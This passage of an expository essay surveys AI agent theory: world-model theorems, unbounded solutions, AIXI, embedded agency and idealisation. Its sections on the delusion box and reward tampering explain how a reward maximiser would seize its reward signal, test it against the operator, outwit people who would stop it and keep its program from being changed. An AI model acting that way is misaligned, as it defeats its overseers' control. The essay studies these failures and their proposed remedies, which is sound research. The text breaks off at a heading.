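Two papers from 2026 extend the theorem to agents that act partly at random. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also replaces the limit on failure at every goal with a limit on average failure, much as in the experiment. It treats each pair of options as a bet. At k = 4 in the table, a robot that presses the wrong button with probability w falls short of the best by a fraction of 0.69w. If that shortfall is at most 10 per cent, the robot presses the wrong button less than 15 per cent of the time. An agent with a low average failure rate must therefore get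 most of the clear-cut bets right, and these are enough to estimate the probabilities.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, requires δ to be below one half for such agents. A robot that always chooses between the two buttons by tossing a coin reveals nothing through its choices, yet it succeeds half the time, which is at least half as often as the best robot.

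For agents that don't use chance, Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. The robot might have to choose between opening the door r times in a row and failing once. The chance of four openings in a row is 0.32, of five 0.24, and of one failure 0.25, so an optimal robot chooses the openings when r is 4 and the failure when r is 5. These two choices are enough to show that the door's chance of opening is between about 0.72 and 0.76, a much narrower range than the six choices in the table gave.

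### What the agent must know about causes

The precursor to these results concerned changes in the environment rather than the goal. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) showed that an agent that keeps making good decisions under a large enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data.

Adapting to changes in the environment requires more knowledge than pursuing many goals in a fixed one. Suppose that air pressure and a barometer needle always move together. An agent that knows how its actions change the two jointly can plan well without knowing which drives the other. But if someone glues the needle in place, an agent that believes the needle drives the pressure will make mistakes. Richens and colleagues point out that transition probabilities generally don't determine which variable drives the other, so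 an agent can succeed at many goals without knowing this.

Nayebi identifies another kind of knowledge that success does not require. Suppose pushing the door and kicking it each work three times in four. An agent can know both figures exactly and still not know whether a kick would have opened the door on an occasion when a push failed. The kick would also have failed if a hidden bolt was blocking the door, but it would have worked three times in four if the two methods fail for unrelated reasons. Both possibilities fit the same transition probabilities, so success at the theorem's goals cannot show which is true.

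### Containing a model and using one

Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They originally titled the paper "General agents need world models" and later replaced "need" with "contain", which is the safer word.

The difference matters because a look-up table like Block's can meet the theorem's conditions. The proof requires an agent to handle only about n paired goals for each transition, not every goal of depth n. The 20-state environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so with 100 attempts for each there are about 200,000 paired goals. A table could store the right first action for each goal, along with directions for getting from any state to any other. We could extract an accurate model from this table, though it contains no transition probabilities as such and couldn't handle a new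 kind of goal.

This weakens one of the paper's more ambitious suggestions, that agents trained on simple tasks may acquire an implicit model that supports tasks they never trained on. Richens and colleagues think this could explain some of the unexpected abilities of large AI systems. That may well happen, but the theorem doesn't show it, because the information helps with a new task only if some part of the agent can retrieve and apply it.

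A better argument that capable agents use models starts from limited memory. According to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no real agent could store an answer to each. Storing the probabilities and working out the answers from them takes far less space. Wentworth's result also supports this argument, since in his problem scarce memory forces the regulator to keep a model and nothing else. But the argument covers only agents with limited resources, and nobody has combined it with the theorem of Richens and colleagues to prove that such agents must plan.

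To find out whether a particular agent uses a model, researchers have to look inside it. They might find a pattern in a neural network that tracks the position in a board game, alter the pattern, and check whether the network's next move suits the altered position. Richens and colleagues point out that researchers usually train a separate program to find the pattern, and some of the model may be in that program instead of the network. Their method avoids this problem because it uses only the agent's choices, but it can miss knowledge if the agent plans too poorly to act on it.

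Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, take a different view of what it means to have a model. They note that artificial life researchers have built many systems that do their tasks apparently without a model, but they show that an observer can always interpret an agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having one. On their account, a model is partly a way of describing the agent. Their theorem is therefore compatible with Brooks's robots, but we learn less from it about what is physically inside them.

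The dispute is harder to settle because people use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) reports that they apply it to anything from video generators to learned simulators, and that even a policy can count as containing one implicitly. If implicit models count, Richens and colleagues have refuted Brooks, at least for agents that meet their conditions, but they have not if a model has to be something the agent consults.

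### Hidden states and endless worlds

The assumption of full observability excludes most situations people care about. A poker player can't see the other hands, and a robot in one room can't see into the next. Cifuentes and Nayebi both extend the theorem to such cases. Cifuentes finds that one can still recover the transition probabilities, which seems to contradict Nayebi's finding that in general one cannot.

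The apparent disagreement comes from their different goals. Cifuentes defines goals in terms of the true states, even if the agent can't see them. A blindfolded robot must therefore know how often the door opens to choose well between red and green, although it may achieve its goal without ever noticing. In his proof, an optimal agent can choose its first button and then move at random, because it has unlimited time and will eventually reach the door often enough. Cifuentes finds this somewhat counterintuitive. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, a robot that sees the same thing everywhere doesn't need to know anything about the world.

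Nayebi tests agents on what they observe. If two histories lead to clearly different predictions, and the tests depend on the difference, a successful agent must distinguish those histories in its memory. This is close to Wentworth's note about the barometer, but it doesn't require perfect choices. When memory is also minimal, any two agents with almost no shortfall must draw the same distinctions, though they may encode them differently. Success can't show which hidden world an agent is in, because different worlds can produce exactly the same observations.

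The finite set of states is a more basic restriction. The method depends on the robot repeatedly pushing the same door in the same state. If the physical universe never returns to an earlier state, as Hibbard argued, nobody could repeat the test exactly. Testers would have to treat similar situations as the same, and the theorem gives no criterion for how similar they must be. The environments in Υ have the same problem, because their responses can depend on the entire history.

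### What the theorems add to the idea of intelligence

The theorem tells us something about what generality requires, because a *general* agent should be able to pursue the paired goals along with all the others. A sceptic could fairly object that these goals are just tests of knowledge, since the robot has to bet on how often the door opens and its bets reveal what it knows about the door. Nayebi says much the same when he remarks that no theorem can force an agent to make distinctions that its goals never test. For example, a pinball player who always aims for the ramp can ignore most of the table. The result for one-step goals also helps clarify what generality requires, because it shows that an agent can make perfect immediate choices with no such knowledge.

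None of this explains how to learn a model. The extraction method also needs a complete list of states, which nobody has for the real world. Richens and colleagues hope that later versions will help people check what an AI system knows, but the theorem is already useful for relating three things that researchers often study separately. Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring what an agent wants, derives the goal from the environment and the policy. Richens and colleagues add the remaining case by deriving the environment from the policy and its goals.

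Conant and Ashby wanted their theorem to guide the study of the brain as engineering guides the study of the heart. Engineers know enough about pumping to say what a heart ought to do and to measure how well it does it. The theorem was too weak to support this, since it counts a constant response as a model. Newer theorems come closer because they establish what knowledge an agent needs for a given level of success and how accurate that knowledge must be.

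These results also imply that limits on learning limit ability. If the available data isn't enough to learn a domain's transition probabilities, no agent trained on that data can be reliably good at long, varied goals there, however its designers build it. To become reliable, the agent would have to keep learning as it acts, at whatever speed the domain allows.

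## Solving a problem with unlimited computing power in order to understand it

Researchers can prove what an agent must know, or how fast it can learn, only after someone has stated the agent's problem exactly. To check whether anyone has, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends asking for a program that would solve the problem on a computer with unlimited speed and memory. He calls such a program an unbounded solution and holds that people who cannot supply one are still confused about the problem. In *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction* (2021), he uses the history of chess machines to argue for this view.

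### From Poe to Deep Blue

In 1836 the writer Edgar Allan Poe published an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a touring exhibit that supposedly played chess by clockwork. Poe correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, so gears can carry it out, as in Charles Babbage's calculating machine. In chess, he thought, the position does not determine the next move, and that move does not determine the opponent's reply.

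Poe had noticed that chess is hard for a machine because a game can continue in so many ways. He did not see that a machine can work through one continuation by fixed steps, go back, and work through the next. The perfect player that Shannon described in 1950 does this. Its search always ends, because a game counts as a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Shannon then described a practical player that looks only a few moves ahead and judges the resulting positions by features such as the number of pieces on each side. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, helped by faster hardware and new ideas such as alpha-beta pruning.

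Yudkowsky's argument has four steps:

1. A program that solves a problem on a real computer would also solve it on an unlimited one.
2. So anyone who cannot state a program that works with unlimited computing cannot state a practical one either.
3. Such a person is confused about what the work consists of, as Poe was about chess.
4. An unbounded solution removes that confusion, and people can then look for an efficient method.

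Yudkowsky grants that an efficient method may take decades to find and may require a new way of thinking about the problem. But Poe wrote about 150 years before a machine could win the world chess championship, and Shannon wrote about 50 years before. On Yudkowsky's account, people spent the century between Poe and Shannon learning what kind of task chess is.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The other two are claims about understanding, and both have exceptions.

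### How much an unbounded solution teaches

People can understand a problem without having a procedure for solving it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's dialogue gives the example of finding where an arbitrary function is highest. Suppose a function gives 0 for every whole number except possibly one, for which it gives 1. A program that checks the numbers one at a time will find the exception if it exists, but will run forever if it doesn't. The question is still clear, as it is for Kolmogorov complexity.

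Solomonoff induction is in the same position, since no program can carry it out exactly. Another commenter, gjm, thinks this spoils the comparison with Shannon, because perfect chess takes a vast but finite amount of computing, whereas Solomonoff's method takes an infinite amount. Shannon also described a weaker player that machines of his time could run to some extent. Even a machine like Babbage's could have looked a move or two ahead and beaten some beginners, which is enough to refute Poe. Someone who doubts that a machine can reason about the world can still object that no possible machine could run Solomonoff's method. Limiting the length of the programs makes the task finite, but gjm argues that any useful limit would still require more computing than the observable universe could supply.

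According to gjm, there are several stages between having no idea how to solve a problem and having a practical method: a solution that needs infinite computing power, then an absurdly large finite amount, then a computer the size of the universe, and then a few thousand times more computing power than we have. Each stage may take as much insight as the one before. Solomonoff took only the first step, and gjm doubts that it was as big as the step from Poe to Shannon.

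This is a fair criticism of the analogy, though gjm accepts that Solomonoff's method can still offer insight. It also led gjm to a version that needs only finite computing. If programs lose weight the longer they run, those with no output yet matter less and less, and one can limit the remaining error. Suppose programs that predict a 1 have a total weight of 0.15, those that predict a 0 have 0.05, and those still running have at most 0.01. The probability of a 1 is then between 0.71 and 0.76. Solomonoff's prior allows no such limit, because a program that is still running keeps its full weight.

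A third commenter compares Solomonoff induction to sorting a list by trying every possible order. Ten names have 3,628,800 orders, while a good sorting method needs at most 25 comparisons and does not resemble the exhaustive one. Someone replies that a person who can write the exhaustive program at least knows what sorting is. Both points seem right, which suggests that we can learn more from some unbounded solutions than from others. The exhaustive sorting program contains only a test for whether a list is in order, while Shannon's search contains an idea that practical chess programs kept, which is to choose the move that leaves the opponent with the least damaging best reply.

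When Veness and colleagues built an approximation of AIXI, they kept its alternation between averaging and maximising and its preference for simple hypotheses, but not its search through all programs.

Engineers can also solve a problem without understanding the solution. A neural network can learn to play strong chess even if nobody can say how it chooses its moves, as long as the designers can state the rules and recognise a win. Yudkowsky's argument therefore supports unbounded analysis as a way to understand a task, but does not show that every builder has to do it.

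Not every lesson that people draw from an unbounded solution depends on that solution. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the enthusiast for Solomonoff's method credits it with showing why complicated hypotheses must, on the whole, be less probable than simple ones. The sceptic points out that any way of counting complications gives the same result, because a limited total probability has to be divided among unlimited possible complications. The enthusiast answers that Yudkowsky found the argument by thinking about Solomonoff induction. That supports the theory's value as a source of ideas, but it is not evidence that the theory is correct.

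### Two ways to go wrong

Yudkowsky himself describes dangers in unbounded analysis. Nobody can run the resulting program, so mistakes that a test would expose may go unnoticed.

Assuming unlimited computing power can remove the difficulty that made a problem interesting. Suppose we want to know how an agent could safely build a successor that shares its goals. With unlimited computing power, we might let the agent simulate the successor exactly and check everything it would ever do. But an agent has to be larger than anything it simulates exactly, so each generation would have to be smaller than the last. This leaves out the original difficulty, which was how an agent can trust a successor that is at least as capable as itself and whose actions it cannot foresee.

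Yudkowsky's remedy is to turn whatever went missing into a new requirement. In this case, the agent must approve its successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do. When he added this requirement and let the agent search without limit for proofs about its successor, the problem was no longer trivial. Nobody knew how to build such an agent, even with unlimited computing power.

The other mistake is to put the difficulty into an undefined term. Someone might say that an ideal chess program picks the move with the greatest "ideal goodness", and call this G. The formula looks exact, but a programmer couldn't implement it without knowing how to calculate G. Similarly, someone could define an agent that maximises its expected reward plus a term for any damage its actions might do to its own hardware, without explaining how to calculate that term. Yudkowsky says a paper that was very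 easy to write may contain either mistake.

AIXI avoids the second, because every symbol in its equation is defined. Yudkowsky considers AIXI a turning point because it let people, for the first time, point to a completely specified agent and show that it would not do what its designers wanted. But AIXI can be criticized for simplifying too much, because it assumes that the agent is separate from the world and interacts with it only through actions and percepts.

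### Why a reward maximiser would take over its reward signal

AIXI maximises the numbers it receives as reward, but nothing in its equation connects these numbers to the sender's purpose. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines what happens when an agent like AIXI can change its own inputs.

They imagine a "delusion box" between the world and the agent. Every observation passes through the box, and part of each action is a program that tells the box what to do with it. At first the box changes nothing, but the agent can program it to replace every reward with 1, the maximum.

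Let P be the probability that the agent gives to the existence of such a box, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P, even if the attempt earns nothing when there is no box. Not using it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if a world without a box always pays the maximum. The first quantity exceeds the second when

$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

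If the agent expects an average of 0.5, it will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that there is one. If it expects 0.9, it may wait until it is about 91 per cent sure. These thresholds rest on the most cautious assumptions at each point, so the agent may start using the box earlier.

Ring and Orseau argue that the problem extends beyond reward. An agent whose goal is to observe a certain result as soon as possible can program the box to show that result, which may take less time than achieving it. An agent rewarded for correct predictions can make the box produce something trivial to predict, such as endless zeros. Both agents cut themselves off from the world in doing so, while the reward maximiser can still receive other information about it.

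Only a fourth agent, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, has no lasting use for the box. The agent itself determines what the box shows, so it learns nothing about the world behind it. This comparison shows why an exact framework is useful. All four agents plan in the same way and differ only in what they value and how they weigh time, so the failure of the other three results from their goals and not from a lack of intelligence.

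Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's program as well. In a simple case, the agent either keeps its original program or turns into a "simpleton" that always sets the box to zero. The original agent gets the maximum reward at every step as long as its program is unchanged, so the best way to collect reward is to keep its program intact. They suggest the same holds for real reward maximisers under reasonable conditions.

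Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, compares the result to experiments in which rats could stimulate the reward circuits of their own brains. Researchers often call such behaviour "wireheading".

Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" and "arguments" because they did not always have full proofs. Hibbard agrees in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that the arguments are incomplete and notes that they do not depend on anything specific to AIXI. He proposes an agent that calculates its utility from a model of the environment instead of directly from its observations. A robot that has to keep a room at 20 degrees would then gain nothing by holding a match under the thermometer, because its model would show that the room was still cold. This works only if someone can identify the room's temperature within a model the robot has built for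 itself.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) looks for design principles that remove the incentive to tamper. One is to make the agent judge every possible future by its current reward function. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for each box it stacks. Today it can either stack eight boxes or rewrite its reward function to give a reward of 100 for doing nothing. An ordinary reward maximiser would rewrite the function, because 100 is more than 8. If the robot instead judged both futures by its current function, it would stack the boxes, since doing nothing would score 0.

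The delusion box may build in the conclusion. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) does without it and starts from what an agent could learn about its goal. Suppose an operator types in a number that expresses how satisfied she is with the state of the world. The agent could hypothesize that its reward depends on her satisfaction, or that it depends on whatever number reaches the machine. Both hypotheses fit every reward it has received so far. If the agent now arranges for a high number to arrive while the operator is unhappy, it gets a high reward, which refutes the first hypothesis but not the second, which no observation could refute.

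Even an agent that considers the second hypothesis unlikely may find it worth testing. Say the agent has 1,000 cycles left, earns an average of 0.6 per cycle, and gives the second hypothesis a probability of 10 per cent. A test that wastes one cycle loses the agent at most 0.6. If the second hypothesis is true, the agent can then earn 1 instead of 0.6 in each of the remaining 999 cycles. The expected gain is about 40.

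Cohen and colleagues say their conclusion requires a few assumptions. The agent must think of both hypotheses, it must not strongly favor the intended one at the start, and it must lose little by testing them. Some available plan must also make interference possible. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a popular summary, says this assumption is false for simple systems with few possible actions. Finally, the agent must be able to outwit the people who would stop it. Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem, including agents that care only about the near future and agents that imitate people, but have concerns about each.

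AIXI needs fewer of these assumptions because its reward is by definition the number it receives. A system that people have trained with rewards may end up valuing something else, just as a monk may believe that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it because he doesn't want to become someone who lives for the drug. The exact result therefore covers agents that maximise reward, but it doesn't establish whether a particular machine is such an agent.

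### The anvil problem

AIXI's separation from the world causes a different kind of failure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts two imaginary agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game by watching the screen and pressing buttons, and nothing in the game can physically affect him. Emmy lives inside the world she acts on. AIXI is a good model of Alexei, but not of Emmy.

Suppose a robot runs an approximation of AIXI and holds an anvil above its own computer. It has seen falling anvils crush things, but none of the environment programs in AIXI's prior contains the computation that chooses the agent's actions. AIXI's equation also takes a maximum over actions in every future cycle, so the agent evaluates each action as if it will go on making the best choice until the end of its lifetime. If dropping the anvil brings a small immediate reward, the robot may expect to collect it and carry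 on as before.

AIXI can represent a kind of death, although people often conclude that it can't. Its prior includes programs that return percepts for a while and then run forever without returning any more. The agent would then receive no further reward, so an agent that expected this to happen would try to prevent it. But AIXI cannot represent the possibility that an accident leaves it alive with a damaged program that makes worse choices. It could still notice that its limbs sometimes fail to carry out its commands, and learn which events make this more likely.

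AIXI's definition counts against another common claim, that AIXI would learn physics, conclude that its computer determines its actions, and decide that its choices make no difference. Every environment program receives the actions as free input, so it does not have to compute them. A program that also computed the actions from physics would normally be longer and would predict the percepts no better.

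In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares says that a theory of agents like Emmy would have to explain how an agent can use its senses to infer a universe that contains and computes the agent, and how it can learn to achieve complex goals in that universe.

### What Wyeth and Hutter proved

Although AIXI is defined exactly, most claims about the problems it would have as part of the world remained informal for years. In *AIXI Agent foundations*, a series of online essays, Cole Wyeth proposes to make these claims rigorous within the theory, and expects that many of the problems can be repaired or will not arise in practice. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) begins with the most direct way to embed AIXI. Researchers had usually assumed this would fail, but had not proved it.

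AIXI's ordinary prior takes the actions as given and explains only the percepts. Wyeth and Hutter's "joint AIXI" treats actions and percepts as a single sequence and predicts all of it with Solomonoff's prior. Each hypothesis then describes the agent as well as its surroundings, so an action becomes evidence about which hypothesis is true. If hypothesis i starts with weight wᵢ, its weight after a history h and an action a is

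$$w_i(ha) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\xi(ha)}$$

where νᵢ(ha) is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the history and the action together, and ξ(ha) is the weighted sum of these probabilities over all hypotheses.

An agent in the L/R game might give equal weight to two hypotheses. Under the first, it presses L 90 per cent of the time and L always pays; under the second, it presses L 10 per cent of the time and L never pays. Ordinary AIXI considers only what each hypothesis implies about whether L pays, so it gives L a 50 per cent chance of paying. Joint AIXI also treats pressing L as evidence for the first hypothesis, so it gives L a 90 per cent chance. Philosophers call this evidential reasoning, because it treats a choice as evidence about the world as well as a cause of what follows.

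Wyeth and Hutter then test joint AIXI's predictions in a very simple environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 in each cycle and receives the same number as its reward. They adapt a 2011 theorem about predicting some of the bits in a sequence to show that, for a certain infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's prior never comes to assign reliably high probability to the correct reward. The total probability it assigns to the correct rewards falls towards zero. Under AIXI's ordinary prior, that probability stays above a fixed positive level, so AIXI learns the rule.

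Solomonoff's rescaling, which makes the probabilities of the next symbol sum to one, removes this failure. Without it, his prior always assigns some probability to the sequence ending. Suppose it gives the correct reward 0.6, the wrong reward 0.001, and the end of the sequence 0.399. After rescaling, the correct reward gets 0.998. Wyeth and Hutter proved that with this rescaling, joint AIXI's predictions become correct in every deterministic environment that a program can approximate from below, whatever the actions are, as long as the interaction never ends. The original prior therefore failed because it kept assigning probability to the sequence ending, not because it kept favouring the wrong reward.

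They doubt that the positive result extends to environments that involve chance, but this remains open. The negative result assumes that an adversary chooses the harmful sequence of actions, which is uncomputable. Joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so nobody knows whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

The usual claim that this kind of embedding simply fails is therefore too strong. It fails in the worst case with the original prior, but it succeeds in deterministic worlds with the rescaled prior. None of these theorems settles the anvil problem, because they concern what an agent can learn to predict, not whether it would protect its computer.

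### An agent that the world computes

A more radical repair is to remove the separation between the agent and its environment. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) does this in two stages. The first moves the agent's program and memory into the environment, which can then read and change them, while an imaginary outside device still runs the program. Such an agent could predict that people will update its code, which neither AIXI nor AIXItl can do even in principle.

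Even at this first stage, no reward-seeking agent can eventually do as well as every other agent in all environments. For any agent, there is an environment that reads its program and gives that agent a reward of 0 forever, while giving every other agent a reward of 1. The agent doesn't have to make a mistake to get 0, because the reward depends on its program and not on what it does.

In the second stage, the environment also runs the agent's program, so the agent gets only as much computing as its world provides. The value of a history becomes

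$$V(\pi_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here π₁ is the agent's initial program, and πₜ is whatever the world has turned it into by step t. The probabilities ρ describe how the world develops, u is the utility of the history so far, and γₜ is the weight given to step t. The best agent is the highest-value initial program of at most l bits.

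The equation has no separate actions or observations, and no maximum in the later steps. The only choice is the initial program, and physics determines everything after that. If an anvil crushes the agent at step 3, the later terms include the crushed agent and the low utility of that outcome. The definition itself therefore accounts for the anvil, because an initial program that leads to this outcome scores badly.

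Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The agent begins as a square pattern of cells, part of which is its "heart". Utility is 1 while the heart survives, but moving patterns from outside can destroy it. If the heart of one initial pattern has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each step, it lasts nine steps on average. If another pattern can dodge or block incoming patterns well enough to raise that chance to 99 per cent, its heart lasts 99 steps on average. The best pattern may therefore have to learn and react in sophisticated ways, though it need not contain the utility function.

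The boundary of the agent may blur or disappear soon after the start. Orseau and Ring see an advantage in being able to ask formally which part of the computation is the agent, or what it means for an agent to die. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but because it assumes so little, they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence.

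Their doubt seems justified. Orseau and Ring don't quite make Yudkowsky's second mistake, since they say ρ should be a universal prior that also reflects what people know about the real world. But their equation is only an instruction to pick the best program, and it doesn't show what that program would do. It also keeps part of the old wall between agent and environment, because the person who picks the initial program compares all the candidates from outside the world, with unlimited computing power. Real programmers are part of the world, as Orseau and Ring point out, and none of them could carry out that comparison.

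### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, keeps an agent that learns and plans. The agent's hypotheses are "universes", each describing the agent and everything around it, including other agents. The agent therefore predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, as joint AIXI does.

Meulemans and colleagues developed the theory mainly for worlds with several learning agents. The original AIXI has a basic problem in such worlds because it considers only computable environments, and an environment that contains another AIXI is uncomputable. When two AIXIs interact, then, neither agent's hypotheses include the truth. A Bayesian agent's predictions are guaranteed to become accurate only if the truth is among its hypotheses, a condition economists call a "grain of truth".

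To meet this condition, they use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. Suppose a program uses the oracle to check whether it is more likely to print 1 than 0, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But a reflective oracle may answer at random when the two probabilities are equal, so it can avoid the contradiction by answering yes half the time, which makes the program print each digit half the time. With such an oracle, each agent can include the others among its hypotheses and predict them while they predict it.

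Self-prediction also changes what the agents do. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, so it is the standard game-theoretic choice. But if the other player is a copy of the same agent, and the agent expects the copy to make the same choice with probability p, its expected score is 3p from cooperating and 5 − 4p from defecting. Cooperating is better when p is above 5/7. If the copy always makes the same choice, cooperating yields 3 points and defecting yields 1.

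Meulemans and colleagues show that the universal prior favours such similarities without any special assumption. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits, specifying two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000 bits. Specifying two copies of one agent takes 1,000 bits for the program and perhaps 20 more to duplicate it, so a universe with two copies starts with 2^980 times the weight of a universe with two unrelated agents.

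Evidential reasoning remains controversial. Causal decision theorists hold that an agent should consider only what its choice causes, and its choice does not cause its copy's choice. They can point out that people who see a doctor are more likely to be ill, but avoiding the doctor does not make anyone healthier. Meulemans and colleagues reply that an agent that is part of the world should take its similarities to other agents into account. They prove that under the grain-of-truth condition, their agents approach an equilibrium in which each agent's behaviour is close to the best response to its own beliefs. An agent's beliefs about actions it never tries may still be wrong, much as under the dogmatic prior.

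This theory addresses a different part of the problem from Orseau and Ring's. It explains how an agent can learn about a world that contains the agent and others like it, but it relies on an oracle that no physical machine could supply exactly. Wyeth and Hutter consider an earlier version of AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent approach, partly because some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a program can approximate the agent better and better. But they think it has a serious limitation because it still assumes unlimited computing, which leaves unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to its own program. An agent that never has to wait for an answer gains nothing from making its program faster.

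## Whether a theory of ideal agents tells us about limited ones

Real agents, both people and machines, run out of time, forget what they have seen, and consider only a few of the actions open to them. It is fair to doubt whether theorems about an agent without these limits tell us anything about real ones.

Physicists use frictionless planes to understand real slopes, even though no plane is frictionless. So anyone who objects that AIXI is false of every real agent must also show that it is a worse kind of simplification than a frictionless plane.

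### Simplifications that fail in the limit

In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), the philosopher Michael Weisberg sorts idealisations by scientists' reasons for making them. In Galilean idealisation, scientists simplify a problem only to make the calculation manageable. A physicist might leave out friction, for example, intending to put it back when better methods or faster computers allow. In minimalist idealisation, scientists keep only the factors that make a difference to what they are explaining and never intend to restore the rest. The textbook explanation of why squeezing a gas raises its pressure ignores collisions between molecules because they don't affect the result. Scientists may also use several incompatible models of one thing for different purposes, as weather forecasters do.

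AIXI can be defended as a Galilean or a minimalist idealisation. The Galilean defence treats it as a blueprint that leaves out computing time, which engineers will have to put back. The minimalist defence treats it as a way to find out how much experience an agent needs, a question to which computing time supposedly makes no difference. This second defence does not require anyone to build anything, but it works only for some questions. It fails, for example, when the question is how soon a machine will read an encrypted message, because computing time is decisive there.

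Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, offers a check that does not depend on the scientist's reasons. For him an idealisation is a second system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties roughly match those of the system under study. One of his examples is a body that falls from rest through thin air. If g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures the friction, its speed after a time t is

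$$v(t) = \frac{g}{k}\left(1 - e^{-kt}\right) = gt - \frac{gkt^2}{2} + \cdots$$

In a vacuum the speed would be exactly gt. If g is 10 metres per second squared, then after one second the body would reach 10 metres per second in a vacuum, 9.5 if k is 0.1, and 9.95 if k is 0.01. Less friction brings the real fall closer to the ideal one, and the remaining error is roughly gkt²/2.

Other idealisations fail in the limit. If a ball of radius 1 is stretched into a longer and longer capsule (a cylinder with rounded ends), the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 2, which is also the ratio for an infinitely long cylinder. If the ball is stretched into an ellipsoid instead, its shape also approaches the infinite cylinder, but its ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36, so the cylinder is a poor guide to the ratio of even a very long ellipsoid. If the ball grows equally in every direction,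 the ratio approaches zero, but there is no infinite ball with that ratio, because no point in space is infinitely far from the centre.

Norton adds that one system can be a good idealisation for some purposes and useless for others. For example, a clay brick is a good model of how a wooden block will stack, but not of how it will float.

### What kind of idealisation AIXI is

AIXI also has to be checked one property at a time. The first is its total score, Υ. Larger and larger finite look-up tables can come as close to that score as one likes, so AIXI is a sound limit for this property, as the cylinder is for the capsules.

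Solomonoff's uncomputable method can learn every computable sequence, but no program can, however powerful. For any program that predicts, there is a computable sequence that does the opposite of each prediction. Inferring from the ideal that a good enough program could learn everything computable would therefore repeat the mistake about the ellipsoids.

AIXI is also no guide to when to stop thinking. An agent that loses even a little with each minute of thought has to decide when to act, but AIXI doesn't because it loses nothing by thinking.

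Even where AIXI is a good guide, nobody can calculate how far an approximation falls short of it, so there is no equivalent of the term gkt²/2.

Whether it is reasonable to assume that the world cannot damage the agent depends on how long the agent lives. If each cycle brings a one-in-a-thousand chance of damage, the chance of any damage over 100 cycles is about 10 per cent, so the assumption may be good enough for many purposes. Over 10,000 cycles, damage is almost certain. A safer world lowers the chance of damage per cycle, but a longer lifetime can cancel that improvement.

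Philosophers disagree about whether scientists can rely on an idealisation they cannot remove. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that the usual account of how idealisations are removed is too idealised. Drawing on examples from physics, they relax the standard for how realistic the replacement theory must be. If they are right, a defender of AIXI could show that a particular result holds in a somewhat more realistic theory, without having to extend it to a real machine. Some results about ideal agents do hold under more realistic assumptions, such as the theorem that general agents contain world models, which still applies to agents that fall short of the best by a fixed fraction.

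### Whether real agents approximate the ideal

One critic raises a different objection to theories of this type, which is that practical predictors don't approximate the ideal. Solomonoff's method averages over all programs, but any predictor we can build is just one of those programs. If averaging and a preference for simple hypotheses are good ideas, a practical predictor has to carry them out inside its own program. The ideal adds only the benefit of doing this over every program at once, which nobody can do. The critic compares this to calling a strong chess player an approximation of the rule "consult every possible player and weight their advice by past results". The player may choose much the same moves, but isn't following that rule even roughly.

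The natural reply is that practical chess programs do use a cut-down version of Shannon's exhaustive search, and it works well. The critic answers that one can approach the same ideal by many routes, and that the ideal doesn't reveal which routes are good. Two series that both add up to π illustrate this:

$$\pi = 4 - \frac{4}{3} + \frac{4}{5} - \frac{4}{7} + \cdots$$

$$\pi = 3 + \frac{4}{2 \cdot 3 \cdot 4} - \frac{4}{4 \cdot 5 \cdot 6} + \frac{4}{6 \cdot 7 \cdot 8} - \cdots$$

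After five terms, the first gives 3.34 and the second gives 3.14. Both approximate π, so this cannot explain why the second is so much closer.

The critic is right that approximating AIXI is not in itself a reason to favor a machine, since a good approximation succeeds on its own merits. But the example also shows that an ideal helps us compare approximations, because we need the value of π, or at least bounds on it, to tell which series is closer. Solomonoff had this role in mind when he called his method a gold standard.

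### When coming closer makes things worse

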